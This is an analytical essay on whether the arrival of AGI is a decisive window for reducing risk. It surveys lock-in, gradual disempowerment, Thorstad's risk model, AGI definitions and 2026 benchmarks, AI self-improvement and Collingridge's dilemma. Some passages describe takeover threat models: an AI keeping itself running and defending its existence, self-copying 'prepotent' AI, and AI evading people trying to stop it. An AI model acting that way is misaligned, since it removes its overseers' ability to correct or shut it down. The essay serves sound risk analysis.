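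A regime can entrench itself permanently in steps only if its hold on power keeps strengthening. If each step has a 90% chance of success, the regime has about a 35% chance of completing ten steps, or roughly ten thousand years in power, and no chance of lasting forever. If the chance of failure instead starts at 10% and halves with each step, the regime has about an 81% chance of never losing power. Nobody knows which pattern a regime with AGI would follow. MacAskill's historical examples mainly show that rulers attempt entrenchment, not that they achieve it. For example, Mary I burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Mass, but Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass a few years later.

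"Lock-in" also means something milder in this literature than the word suggests. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call a feature of the world locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was unpredictable beforehand and far fewer outcomes have a real chance afterwards. The rulers could still change their minds, although they probably won't. MacAskill accepts that no sharp line separates lock-in from ordinary path-dependence, in which earlier events affect later ones.

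MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so a fall of a third reduces the typical spread of outcomes by only about 18%. The estimate is an average over the many ways this century could go. It could reflect a one-in-three chance that this century settles everything, or a near certainty that it settles a few things. Either way, it supports Glenn's premise much less than the phrase "lock-in" might suggest.

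The essay also implies that the process that settles the long-term future may begin long before AGI arrives and continue for decades afterwards. MacAskill thinks a group could already have set out on a path to permanent control, and suggests that the American founders may have done so. If the United States built superintelligence first and based AGI-enforced institutions on liberal ideas, the Constitution written in 1787 would have shaped the far future. Most of what entrenches a regime, such as control of robots or star systems, would still come after AGI.

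### Design choices that later systems inherit

The mildest way for AGI to settle the future is through early design choices, without a takeover or a tyrant. Developers choose how to build and train the first general systems, other people build on them, and eventually the choices become too hard to change. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, calls such choices "foundational imprints". For example, some Chinese models refuse politically sensitive questions, in line with the country's rules for generative AI, and Elon Musk promoted the chatbot Grok as "anti-woke". Companies also have to decide whether to let others download a model or keep it on their own servers, and industries then grow up around that decision.

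Jedlička compares this to the choice of railway gauge, the distance between the rails. In Britain, the Gauge Act of 1846 settled a fight between companies that had built to different widths. The United States had more than twenty incompatible gauges until the Union's victory in the Civil War helped make one of them the standard. The choices lasted because every new line had to connect with the existing ones.

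In both countries, though, the lasting choice came after the railways were running. Parliament did not need to fix the gauge before the first train ran. A choice can also be permanent without mattering very much. A gauge that lasts for centuries does not determine who can afford a ticket or whether an army uses the line to invade its neighbour.

An early choice about an AI system's traits will settle something important only if developers build later systems from earlier ones, the traits survive that process, and nobody with the power to remove them wants to. The first condition often holds, since companies reuse data, code and methods, and train new models partly on what older ones produce. The other two are less certain. A company that dislikes how its chatbot behaves can retrain it. Jedlička's examples show that today's models reflect the wishes of the companies and governments behind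 them, but they don't show that a model built in 2040 will reflect those same wishes.

The 2023 paper contains two versions of Glenn's claim about "initial conditions". In the stronger version, they determine how superintelligence treats people, so getting them right raises the chance of a good future from zero to certainty, and nothing anyone does later makes any difference. In the weaker version, they only influence how it treats people, and getting them right might raise the chance from 50% to 55%. That could still justify a great deal of work, but the work would be worth a twentieth as much in this example. People would also have to compare it with whatever they could do later, because later work would affect the outcome too.

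The rest of the paper fits the weaker claim better. Glenn expects an AGI to rewrite its own code continually, so he wants its audits to be continual, "not an annual event like a financial audit". An AGI that can rewrite its code might also rewrite its initial conditions, so those conditions last only while somebody enforces them. In the most hopeful of Glenn's three scenarios, a UN agency uses its own AGI to keep improving the rules, because nothing else can keep up with the other AGIs. That good outcome depends on constant correction after AGI arrives. In the worst scenario, superintelligence emerges unnoticed from many AGIs interacting with one another, with people and with devices online. Even perfect initial conditions for one AGI would not determine much in that scenario.

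### Harm that builds up without a decisive moment

Other researchers doubt that there will be a single event to prepare for. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humanity could permanently lose control even if AI improves step by step and no AI ever tries to seize power.

Kulveit and colleagues begin by asking why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. People steer them deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that economies and governments need people. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and workers have received around 60% of national income for over a century. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to educate them, and even a dictator needs soldiers, who may refuse to shoot.

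If AI does the work, those reasons weaken. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live mainly on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and tend to give them less say. An AI-run economy could put every country in that position without anyone planning it, even if every AI does exactly what its owner asked. Companies that insist on human decisions would lose business to competitors that let AI decide, and a country would worry about keeping human generals if its neighbour had replaced them with AI.

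The result could be fairly comfortable, with people living well on state payments or investments while deciding almost nothing. It could also be much worse, if AI companies bid up the price of land and energy until people can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues also expect some obvious remedies to backfire. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, it replaces lost wages but leaves citizens dependent for money on a government that no longer needs them.

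Kasirzadeh describes a different kind of build-up. In her "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller AI-driven harms weaken society until it can no longer absorb a shock. In her example, set in 2040, convincing fakes have made public debate nearly impossible, criminals have turned household devices into networks that attack power grids, states watch everybody, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Society could survive any one of these harms, but together they make it so fragile that it collapses after an event it would once have coped with. In the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, by contrast, the economy may still be growing well.

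Both accounts give reason to doubt that AGI's arrival is the decisive moment. *Gradual Disempowerment* also challenges Glenn's remedy, since every AGI could pass an audit for obedience, honesty and a working off-switch while people went on losing influence. But neither account denies that the future can become fixed. Kulveit and colleagues expect the loss of human influence to eventually become effectively irreversible. They disagree with Bostrom about how the future would become fixed and whether anyone would notice at the time.

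There is little evidence yet about which way things are going. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) presents what it calls the first large-scale empirical evidence that conversations with AI assistants have meaningful potential to disempower their users. It also says that AI assistants can be expected to empower people greatly in many cases. The study covers only individual users in particular situations. A user relying too heavily on a chatbot is very different from a government no longer needing taxpayers, so the study cannot confirm or refute the larger claim.

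Jedlička objects that people hardly fight back in either story. Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group describe feedback that makes matters worse, but leave out feedback that would slow the process. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers wrecked threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers struck in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than weavers were. Jedlička also doubts that the whole world would go the same way, because the European Union, China and the United States have such different institutions.

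The Luddites, however, are an odd precedent for successful resistance, and Jedlička concedes that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived direct impact. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that strikes and uprisings would stop working if AI replaced both workers and soldiers. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and an uprising can work because soldiers may change sides. Resistance would then be most effective early on, while companies and governments still depend on people. This is a good reason to act during the transition, but it concerns laws, unions and elections and has little to do with the initial conditions of an AGI. People's bargaining power could shrink over decades whether or not anyone ever announces an AGI.

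Jedlička also suggests that the largest upheaval could come before AGI, because people expect AGI to arrive. A rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, as customers rush to withdraw their money. In the same way, a widespread belief that AGI is about to put one group permanently in charge could start a conflict that AGI itself would never have caused.

### What a safe passage is worth

If AGI could end human history or permanently set its course, helping humanity through the transition seems extremely valuable. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, shows that how valuable it is depends on how dangerous life is afterwards.

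The argument starts from a simple model, which Thorstad takes from Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Each century of human existence is worth v. In every century the chance of extinction is r, and nothing of value happens after extinction. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − r, this one and the next with probability (1 − r)², and so on. Adding up all the centuries gives the expected value of the future:

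v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

With a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth only 4v. With a risk of 0.1%, it is worth 999v.

Suppose someone removes all of this century's risk but can't affect later centuries. If r is 20%, people are certain of this century, worth v, and then face the same prospects as before, worth 4v. The total goes from 4v to 5v, a gain of v. If r is 2%, it goes from 49v to 50v, and the gain is again v. However dangerous the present is, making it perfectly safe gains only one century, because the following centuries are just as dangerous.

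Thorstad does not think v is trivial, since it includes everything good in a century of human life. He is arguing against the belief that reducing existential risk is astronomically more valuable than, say, fighting poverty. But his model also bears on when to reduce risk. If the risk is 20% in every century, then as seen from today, removing this century's risk is worth v and removing next century's is worth 0.8v. The difference arises only because humanity might not survive to see the next century, so if every century is equally dangerous, none is much of a window for reducing risk.

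The answer is very different if the danger passes. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one. Humanity then has an 80% chance of a future worth 1,000v, which gives an expected value of 800v. Removing this century's risk raises that to 1,000v, a gain of 200v.

Thorstad's more general formula covers dangerous periods that last longer. If the danger lasts N centuries and the future after that is worth S, removing all of this century's risk gains

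v[1 − (1 − r)^N] + r(1 − r)^(N−1) × S

The table gives the gain as a multiple of v, for a risk of 20% a century until the danger ends.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 16 | 8.8 | 3.6 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 0.1% | 200 | 160 | 83 | 28 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| 0.01% | 2,000 | 1,600 | 820 | 269 | 30 | 1.0 |

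The model gives large values only if the period of danger is short and the world afterwards is very safe. Other changes to the model add less value. If a century's value were proportional to its place in the sequence, removing this century's 20% risk would gain 5v. If every century were instead worth v, cutting the risk in all of them by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, would gain only five ninths of v.

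The risk might fall and stay low if humanity became wiser, as the astronomer Carl Sagan and Ord both hoped. Thorstad finds this explanation vague, and too weak where it is specific. For example, if countries acted as one, each would weigh the safety of all humanity, not just its own citizens. But several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's population, so the stakes for them would rise at most twentyfold.

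Thorstad thinks the best argument comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argues that richer societies will choose to spend more on safety. In Aschenbrenner's model, risk grows with consumption and shrinks with spending on protection. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they shift their efforts towards protection and the risk falls towards zero.

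But consumption has little to do with the dangers that worry people most. Engineered pandemics and misaligned AI come from new technology, as do some protective measures that are themselves dangerous. For example, a system that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it. Every country would also prefer the others to pay for protection.

Settling other planets would guard against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the existential risk from all natural causes over the next century at about one in ten thousand, compared with one in six for existential risk overall. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would stop a superintelligence that had taken over the Earth. Real protection would require settlements light years apart, which he expects to take many millennia. MacAskill's figures for near-light-speed spacecraft suggest that AGI could make such settlements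 possible much sooner, although an AI that had taken over could presumably use the same spacecraft.

The most relevant reason here is that AI itself could end the danger, for instance by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every existential risk. Thorstad mentions this in a footnote and sets it aside. The mechanisms in Forethought's essay show how it might work. If society had already discovered all the important technologies, no new invention would catch it by surprise, and if AGI enforced its laws, nobody could secretly create a plague. McAleese and Bostrom make a similar assumption when they treat a safe launch as the end of the danger.

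The arrival of AGI could make the following years more dangerous. It could speed up the invention of weapons before anyone has worked out how to defend against them, and several powers with AGIs of their own might go to war. Even if these AGIs are aligned, they will prevent neither danger unless the powers that control them agree to use them for that purpose, or one power defeats the rest.

MacAskill gives another reason to lower the figures, which is that Thorstad's model counts everything after human extinction as worthless. MacAskill thinks another species would more likely than not eventually evolve and build a civilisation, and that if none did, aliens might still settle this part of the universe. If those civilisations would be as good as ours, preventing extinction is worth perhaps 75% less, which would reduce the 200v to around 50v. An AI takeover might not leave an empty world either,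 since the AIs would probably build their own civilisation. Anyone who wants to prevent a takeover for the sake of the far future therefore has to believe that the AIs' civilisation would be worse than a human one.

If AGI's arrival only influences what comes later, new dangers will keep arising, and the gain from a safe transition falls towards v. For the gain to reach hundreds of v, the risk must stay low for thousands of years, and the most plausible way to achieve that is a lasting AI-enforced order of the kind Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe. But such an order could just as well preserve a dictatorship, in which case a century of survival might be worth far less than v, or even have negative value.

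## Can the transition be recognised?

Glenn wants rules in force before AGI exists, and governments can manage that only if they can tell when AGI is close. Researchers disagree about what AGI is as well as when it will arrive. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists definitions that range from an intelligence about as flexible and reliable as a person's to AI that outdoes the smartest people at every cognitive skill. AI could meet the first definition many years before it meets the second.

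### Rival definitions

In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) graded AI systems by performance and generality. An "emerging" system does at least as well as an unskilled person, a "competent" one matches the median skilled adult, and an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile. Above these are two more levels, the higher of which is for systems that outperform everyone. Every level has a narrow and a general form. A system is rated general at a given level if it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills.

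Morris and colleagues classified the September 2023 version of ChatGPT as "emerging AGI", because it wrote short essays competently but was weaker at mathematics and at getting facts right. Nobody had yet built "competent AGI", the level they thought was closest to what most people meant by AGI.

On this scheme, becoming general and reaching human level are separate events, and ChatGPT was already general in 2023, though not very good. Glenn treats the two events as one when he writes of a transition from narrow to general AI. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts a further objection from Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, that Morris and colleagues allow only two degrees of generality, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel prefer five, based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered, which leaves no single point where a system goes from narrow to general.

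*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper scores models using tests adapted from those psychologists use on people. Ten abilities, such as reasoning, vision and speed, count for 10% each, and AGI requires 100%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to learn something new and keep it. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead, because a system could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia, with no lasting memory.

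Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, distinguishes minimal AGI from full AGI. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do, while full AGI can also do what only exceptional people manage, such as devising a scientific theory or composing a symphony. Legg expects three to six years between the two. In 2023 he told Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, that to check for AGI, researchers would give a machine a very wide range of tests and then try hard to find an ordinary cognitive task at which it still did worse than people. If they couldn't find one, he would call the machine AGI for all practical purposes.

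Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Legg, has a more demanding definition of AGI. *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026) quotes him as saying in January 2026 that an AGI must have every cognitive ability that people have, including Einstein's and Picasso's, and be able to control a body. He thought the systems of the time were nowhere near this. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, which owns DeepMind, had already told Hindustan Times' *Neural Dispatch* (2025) that "we already have AGI". Three senior people at one company, with access to much the same evidence, thus place the same event years apart.

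Some of this disagreement is about which people to compare the AI with. Morris and colleagues use adults who have the relevant skill. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. An AI that drafts contracts better than most adults but worse than most lawyers would pass when compared with the representative sample but fail when compared with skilled adults.

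Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind want to test an AI system on ten mental faculties and report a profile showing the share of people it outperforms in each. They could not yet do this properly because existing tests leave large gaps in learning, attention, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking). Many good tests are also public, so the answers may be in a model's training data.

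### The claim that AGI is already here

In February 2026 *Nature* published a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields include philosophy, linguistics and computer science. They argued that current language models are already AGI by reasonable standards.

Chen and his co-authors want people to judge machines as they judge one another. A person can be intelligent without knowing everything or avoiding all mistakes. People also infer intelligence from what others say and do, without looking inside their heads. In Johnson's description of the argument for the University of California, the evidence falls into three tiers. The first is ordinary literacy and conversation. In a 2025 Turing test, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The second is expert work, such as winning gold at olympiads or solving PhD-level problems in several fields.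 The third is revolutionary discovery, which very few people achieve. Chen and his co-authors think the best models have reached the first two tiers.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reply that this confuses test results with intelligence. AGI originally meant competence that extends to unfamiliar situations, and a good score on a fixed test is poor evidence of that, especially when companies train their models on similar questions. Psychologists once trained pigeons to pick out photographs with people in them. The pigeons also succeeded with new photographs, but that did not show they could reason flexibly about anything else. The paper also cites a comparison in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. Their ratings often agreed, but when there was little evidence, people tended to withhold judgement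 while the models stayed confident.

In their reply, they explain some of AI's solutions to open mathematical problems by saying that the problems were obscure. That can't explain how an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture in May 2026, because the conjecture, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946, was well known.

Other critics care about how a machine arrives at its answers. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argues that engineers know language models work by statistical prediction, and that this is enough to explain their behaviour without supposing that they understand anything. In the comments below Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin gives the old example of an enormous table that would pass any typed test because it lists a suitable reply to every possible message, but that nobody would call intelligent.

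These objections may be right about intelligence, but they matter little for risk. If an enormous lookup table could run a cyberattack or design a better AI, a government would have just as much reason to worry. The objection about unfamiliar situations matters more, because a system that is unreliable in them is less able to take over a company's research or get around people trying to stop it.

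Chen and his co-authors believe that AGI has already arrived, but according to Daily Nous, they accept that general intelligence has no "bright line" test and that any exact threshold is arbitrary. They therefore can't say when it arrived, which is a problem for anyone who wants to act before AGI does.

### The definitions applied to December 2026

Three measures give an idea of what the best systems can now do. One is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* says the games test how well a system copes with novelty and ambiguity, plans, and adapts. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in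 Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

The Remote Labor Index measures how often judges rate an AI agent's work on real freelance projects as at least as good as a professional's. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, when the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

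The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI, the research group behind it, put GPT-4 at 126 in March 2023 and Claude Fable 5 at 162 in June 2026. In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November, the group gave Fable 5.2 a record 174. No score on this scale marks AGI, so the index can show how fast systems are improving but not how close they are to AGI.

| Definition | What a system must do | Position in December 2026 |
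|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues: emerging AGI | Do many kinds of task at least as well as an unskilled person | Past, since 2023 at the latest |
| Chen and his co-authors | Show the broad, flexible competence of an individual person | Past |
| Glenn: early AGI | Equal or surpass people in diverse cognitive tasks | Past |
| Morris and colleagues: competent AGI | Match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks | Under way |
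| Glenn: middle AGI | Rewrite its own code and improve itself | Under way, with people still in charge |
| Legg: minimal AGI | Do the cognitive tasks that most people do | Ahead, but probably close |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Score 100% across ten human abilities | Ahead |
| Legg's full AGI, and Hassabis | Do everything the human mind can do | Ahead |

Several of these are judgement calls. The Remote Labor Index is the closest to a test of competent AGI, since it compares AI with skilled people doing real work. Taken alone, a score of 41% falls a little short of "most tasks", but freelance projects aren't typical of all cognitive work, and AI does much better at mathematics and programming. A reasonable person could therefore think that competent AGI was reached recently or soon will be.

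Under the definition that Hendrycks and colleagues use, a system with full marks for everything except storing long-term memories, and none for that, would score 90% and fall short of general AI. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that in April, Hassabis still counted memory and continual learning among the unsolved problems.

Legg said in September 2026 that it was premature to declare AGI achieved, although executives at Nvidia and OpenAI had recently done so. CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports* adds that he stood by his 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028. In late November, according to Digg, he gave a provisional 65%. The question is close under his own test, which is to look for tasks that people can do and machines can't. In March, ARC-AGI-3 had a whole set of such tasks, but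 by November it was nearly useless for finding them. The freelance projects that AI still fails count for little in this test, because most people would fail them too.

Glenn's early AGI asks only for "diverse" tasks, a standard that current systems plainly meet.

A treaty that took effect "when AGI arrives" could therefore apply now, in a year or two, or much later. Forecasts change too, so they can't settle the date. In December 2025, Hassabis expected AGI in five to ten years; by October 2026, he expected it in two to three. Tom's Guide reports that he meant some of his more urgent language to make governments and the public take the technology seriously, so a change in his tone may not reflect a change in the evidence.

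### Sudden and continuous progress

How easily the transition can be recognised depends partly on the speed of progress. Progress can be continuous, with each system only a little better than the one before, or sudden, with a single system or a few months' work bringing advances that would normally take years.

Sudden progress makes a window short and easy to miss. In a July 2026 interview, Ord pointed out that people first encountered weak versions of cars and guns and learned from harms they could survive. If AI made five years of progress in one year, people might not experience the failures that would otherwise have led to regulation or better safety methods. Researchers would need to have any useful work ready before the jump, when they know least about what they are preparing for.

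If AI progresses continuously, people get more practice in dealing with it but no clear signal of the transition. In a 2024 interview recounted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, Altman said that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time, and that people would probably disagree about the month or even the year it arrived. A parliament that waits for an obvious sign before regulating AI systems might not act until its own ministries can't work without them.

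Continuous progress can also be too fast for governments to respond in time. Suppose that a government first takes notice when AI reaches a certain score on Epoch AI's index, that serious danger begins 28 points higher, and that a law takes 18 months to pass. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate the government has two years, which is enough time to pass the law. If scores rose twice as fast, the law would come six months too late, even if no single model were ever much better than the last.

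Between March and November 2026, the best score on the index rose from about 159 to 174, a little over a year's progress at the usual rate. In the same eight months, the best standard score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to over 70%. A fairly smooth rise in overall ability can therefore include an abrupt rise in one ability. If that ability were designing viruses instead of playing games, a government that tracked only overall ability would get very little warning.

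### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Continuous progress could become sudden through an intelligence explosion, in which AI does the research that improves AI. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of Forethought says that fewer than a hundred top researchers may be driving today's biggest innovations. A company whose AI matched them could run thousands or millions of copies. The article also cites an estimate, based on interviews with AI researchers, that progress could become two to 20 times faster. Davidson's own estimates include a thousandfold leap in capabilities within a year.

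Google DeepMind looked for signs of this in its own work and reported in October 2026 that research had not sped up significantly overall, according to a Russian news article, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). The company based its assessment on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists. AI wrote more than 75% of its production code, and AI agents handled 11.9% of code changes entirely on their own in September, up from 7.5% in April. People still had to contribute to the rest, and they chose the research directions, designed the experiments and worked out what had gone wrong in training.

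DeepMind also tracks its models with an index built from 92 tests. The index rose by 0.091 points a month before April 2026 and by 0.118 afterwards. This 30% increase in the rate was not statistically significant, but that is weak evidence against a speed-up, because a real acceleration of 30% could easily be indistinguishable from noise over a few months. DeepMind's new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power.

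Other people at Google were more enthusiastic. Its co-founder Sergey Brin said at about the same time that the company was moving towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, told an interviewer that in the four weeks after Argon's launch, engineers submitted 30% more code changes and had to reverse a third fewer, according to Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'*. *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) reports that on 30 November Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had replaced Hassabis as head of DeepMind in August, credited self-improvement with the recent leap in its models' abilities.

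Kavukcuoglu's remark and the October report may both be accurate. The report's figures stop in September, and DeepMind has released other models since Argon. "Self-improvement" can also mean anything from writing routine code to inventing a new kind of network. But the remark, as reported, includes no figures to support it, unlike the October report, and a company chief has commercial reasons to say that progress is speeding up.

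Ord thinks an intelligence explosion is credible but probably won't happen. He contrasts the old idea of a program that repeatedly rewrites itself before anyone can intervene with the present situation, in which thousands of researchers work with AI systems that gradually take over more of the work. Writing code may not be the bottleneck in research. If it takes up half of researchers' time and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole job goes only about 1.8 times faster, because the other half takes as long as before. Ord also suggests that even if AI could do everything researchers do, progress might level off because of growing complexity or some fundamental limit.

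In July, Ord said that current systems had not shown they could choose the right experiments, notice the important conceptual problems or invent new architectures. The claim about choosing experiments has since become harder to defend. In October, Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* reported how Claude Opus 5.5 performed on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Claude designed the experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and Claude drew the conclusions. It used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 human experts on each task. This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

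That is strong evidence that AI can choose experiments well once somebody has set the task, but much weaker evidence that it can decide which problems are worth working on, because the researchers had chosen all eight. This fits DeepMind's finding that people still set the direction of its research. Ord worries that even a temporary speed-up could let AI's abilities advance faster than safety work and give the first company to benefit an overwhelming lead.

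### Objections to watching for AGI

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, think AGI is the wrong thing to watch for. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they contrast it with the atomic bomb. The first nuclear test was unmistakable and had immediate consequences, but they expect no such change on the day a company builds AGI, and they doubt anyone will recognise the day when it comes. If they are right, a government could not use a company's announcement of AGI to decide what to do.

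Their longer essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), explains why they expect slow change. Developers have to turn a new method into products, and then firms and public bodies have to reorganise around those products. Factory owners took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because they first had to redesign their buildings and ways of working. Kapoor and Narayanan also distinguish what an AI can do from the power people give it, and think the danger lies mostly in the power. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel agree in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) that generality alone does not transform society, because a technology also has to keep improving, spread through the economy and lead to further inventions.

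This argument is a good one about jobs and economic growth, because AI can't replace many workers until many employers use it. It is less convincing about AI research, because developers are the first to use their own AI. AI wrote 25% of Google's new code in 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% by April 2026, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). Google made this change without decades of reorganisation or the need to find outside buyers. If the main danger is a developer using its AI internally to build a stronger one, slow adoption elsewhere offers little protection.

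AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin nonprofit that studies automated decision-making, objected in September 2025 that talk of AGI draws attention away from systems already in use. Auditing a future machine does nothing for someone who has lost benefits because of a faulty program today. At the United Nations, though, AGI seems to get less attention than current problems. Glenn's May 2026 slides quote Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, as regretting that the panel has no working group on AGI. He said its members worry much more about current harms, human rights and inequality, and that some resist discussing a possible loss of control because they find it too hypothetical. AlgorithmWatch's objection is a fair warning to people who work only on AGI, but it doesn't show that AGI gets too much attention overall.

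In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), Andrew Critch and David Krueger call an AI "prepotent" if deploying it would change the world at least as much as humanity has and people could not stop it. They argue that such an AI would not have to be general. One that could copy itself fast enough might be unstoppable even if it was bad at most things people do, and a government waiting for AGI would miss it.

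### Watching particular abilities instead

The obvious answer to these objections is to watch for the abilities that make AI dangerous instead of asking whether a system is AGI. Even Hendrycks and colleagues, who worked on a definition of AGI, list several that could arrive before or after it. An AI might be able to engineer a pandemic virus, attack power grids and banks, or keep itself running indefinitely and defend its own existence. What they call recursive AI could do all AI research and development without people. Morris and colleagues had already noted that the order in which abilities arrive matters, since an AI that masters chemical engineering before it has any ethical judgement may be dangerous.

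Some companies already work this way. Google DeepMind's safety framework sets "critical capability levels" for misuse, AI research and misalignment (an AI pursuing aims its makers did not intend). For AI research, the company tracks how much AI speeds up the work separately from how much of the work AI can do alone, because either could add to the risk by itself. In his slides, Glenn also attributes a test to the head of Microsoft AI, who would shut a system down once it could improve itself by rewriting its code, set its own goals, acquire resources and act autonomously, all without human involvement.

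Automated research is the most useful of these abilities for marking a window. Davidson calls the time when the most extreme risks emerge a "crucial period", in which it matters most to go slowly. The window would then open when AI starts to speed up research noticeably and close when research no longer needs people. Both ends are easier to observe than the arrival of general intelligence, and neither depends on whether a language model understands anything. Watching for specific abilities also partly answers Critch and Krueger, since a government can look for self-copying or virus design in a system that is bad at everything else, though it still has to think of the dangerous ability in advance.

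A government would depend on the companies for nearly all the evidence, and the evidence so far is hard to interpret. The share of code changes that DeepMind leaves entirely to AI agents rose by 4.4 percentage points between April and September 2026. That share would reach 100% in about eight years if it kept rising by the same number of points, or in about two years if it kept growing by the same proportion. The consultancy Gladstone AI interviewed staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind for an October 2026 report, and they expected full self-improvement to begin within three to 12 months.

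## Is it easier to act before than after?

If AI will soon be able to do AI research without people, governments have to decide what to do before that happens and what can wait. Waiting does little harm if they can correct a bad start later, and is sensible if nobody yet knows what needs correcting. Glenn's argument therefore depends on both its third premise, that useful action is possible before the transition is complete, and its fourth, that the same action afterwards is too late or much harder.

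David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, argued in 1980 that people can still change a technology while it is new, but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are obvious, companies have invested in the technology and customers rely on it. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes his conclusion that by then "control has become costly and slow". For example, Americans had bought millions of cars before scientists worked out in the 1950s that exhaust fumes were causing the smog in Los Angeles.

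Glenn relies on the half of the dilemma about control. The half about knowledge counts against him, because it implies that early rules will often address the wrong thing. The transition can be a window for reducing risk only if there is a middle period when people know enough to choose good rules and still have enough control to enforce them.

### Knowledge and control

Collingridge's dilemma does not guarantee a good middle stretch. Let k be the chance that a rule written at a given time would address the real danger, and c the chance that governments could get companies to obey it. If the two are independent, the chance of success is k × c. Suppose that k rises over time from 10% to 90% while c falls from 90% to 10%. The chance of success is then 9% at the start and 9% at the end, but the middle could go in several ways:

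- If both are 50% halfway through, the chance of success is 25%.
- If knowledge comes quickly and control lasts, both might be 80%, which gives 64%.
- If control fades before knowledge arrives, both might be 20%, which gives 4%. The middle is then the worst time to act.

Edward Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* examines how this has gone in practice by comparing about half a century of environmental and safety problems. Regulators did well when a new technology caused a familiar kind of harm. A new factory process may be hard to understand, but chemists already know what sulphur dioxide does to lungs. In these cases control often grew with time. Campaigners for cleaner air tended to lose the first few disputes, then win once there was more pollution to point to and engineers had shown they could reduce it cheaply.

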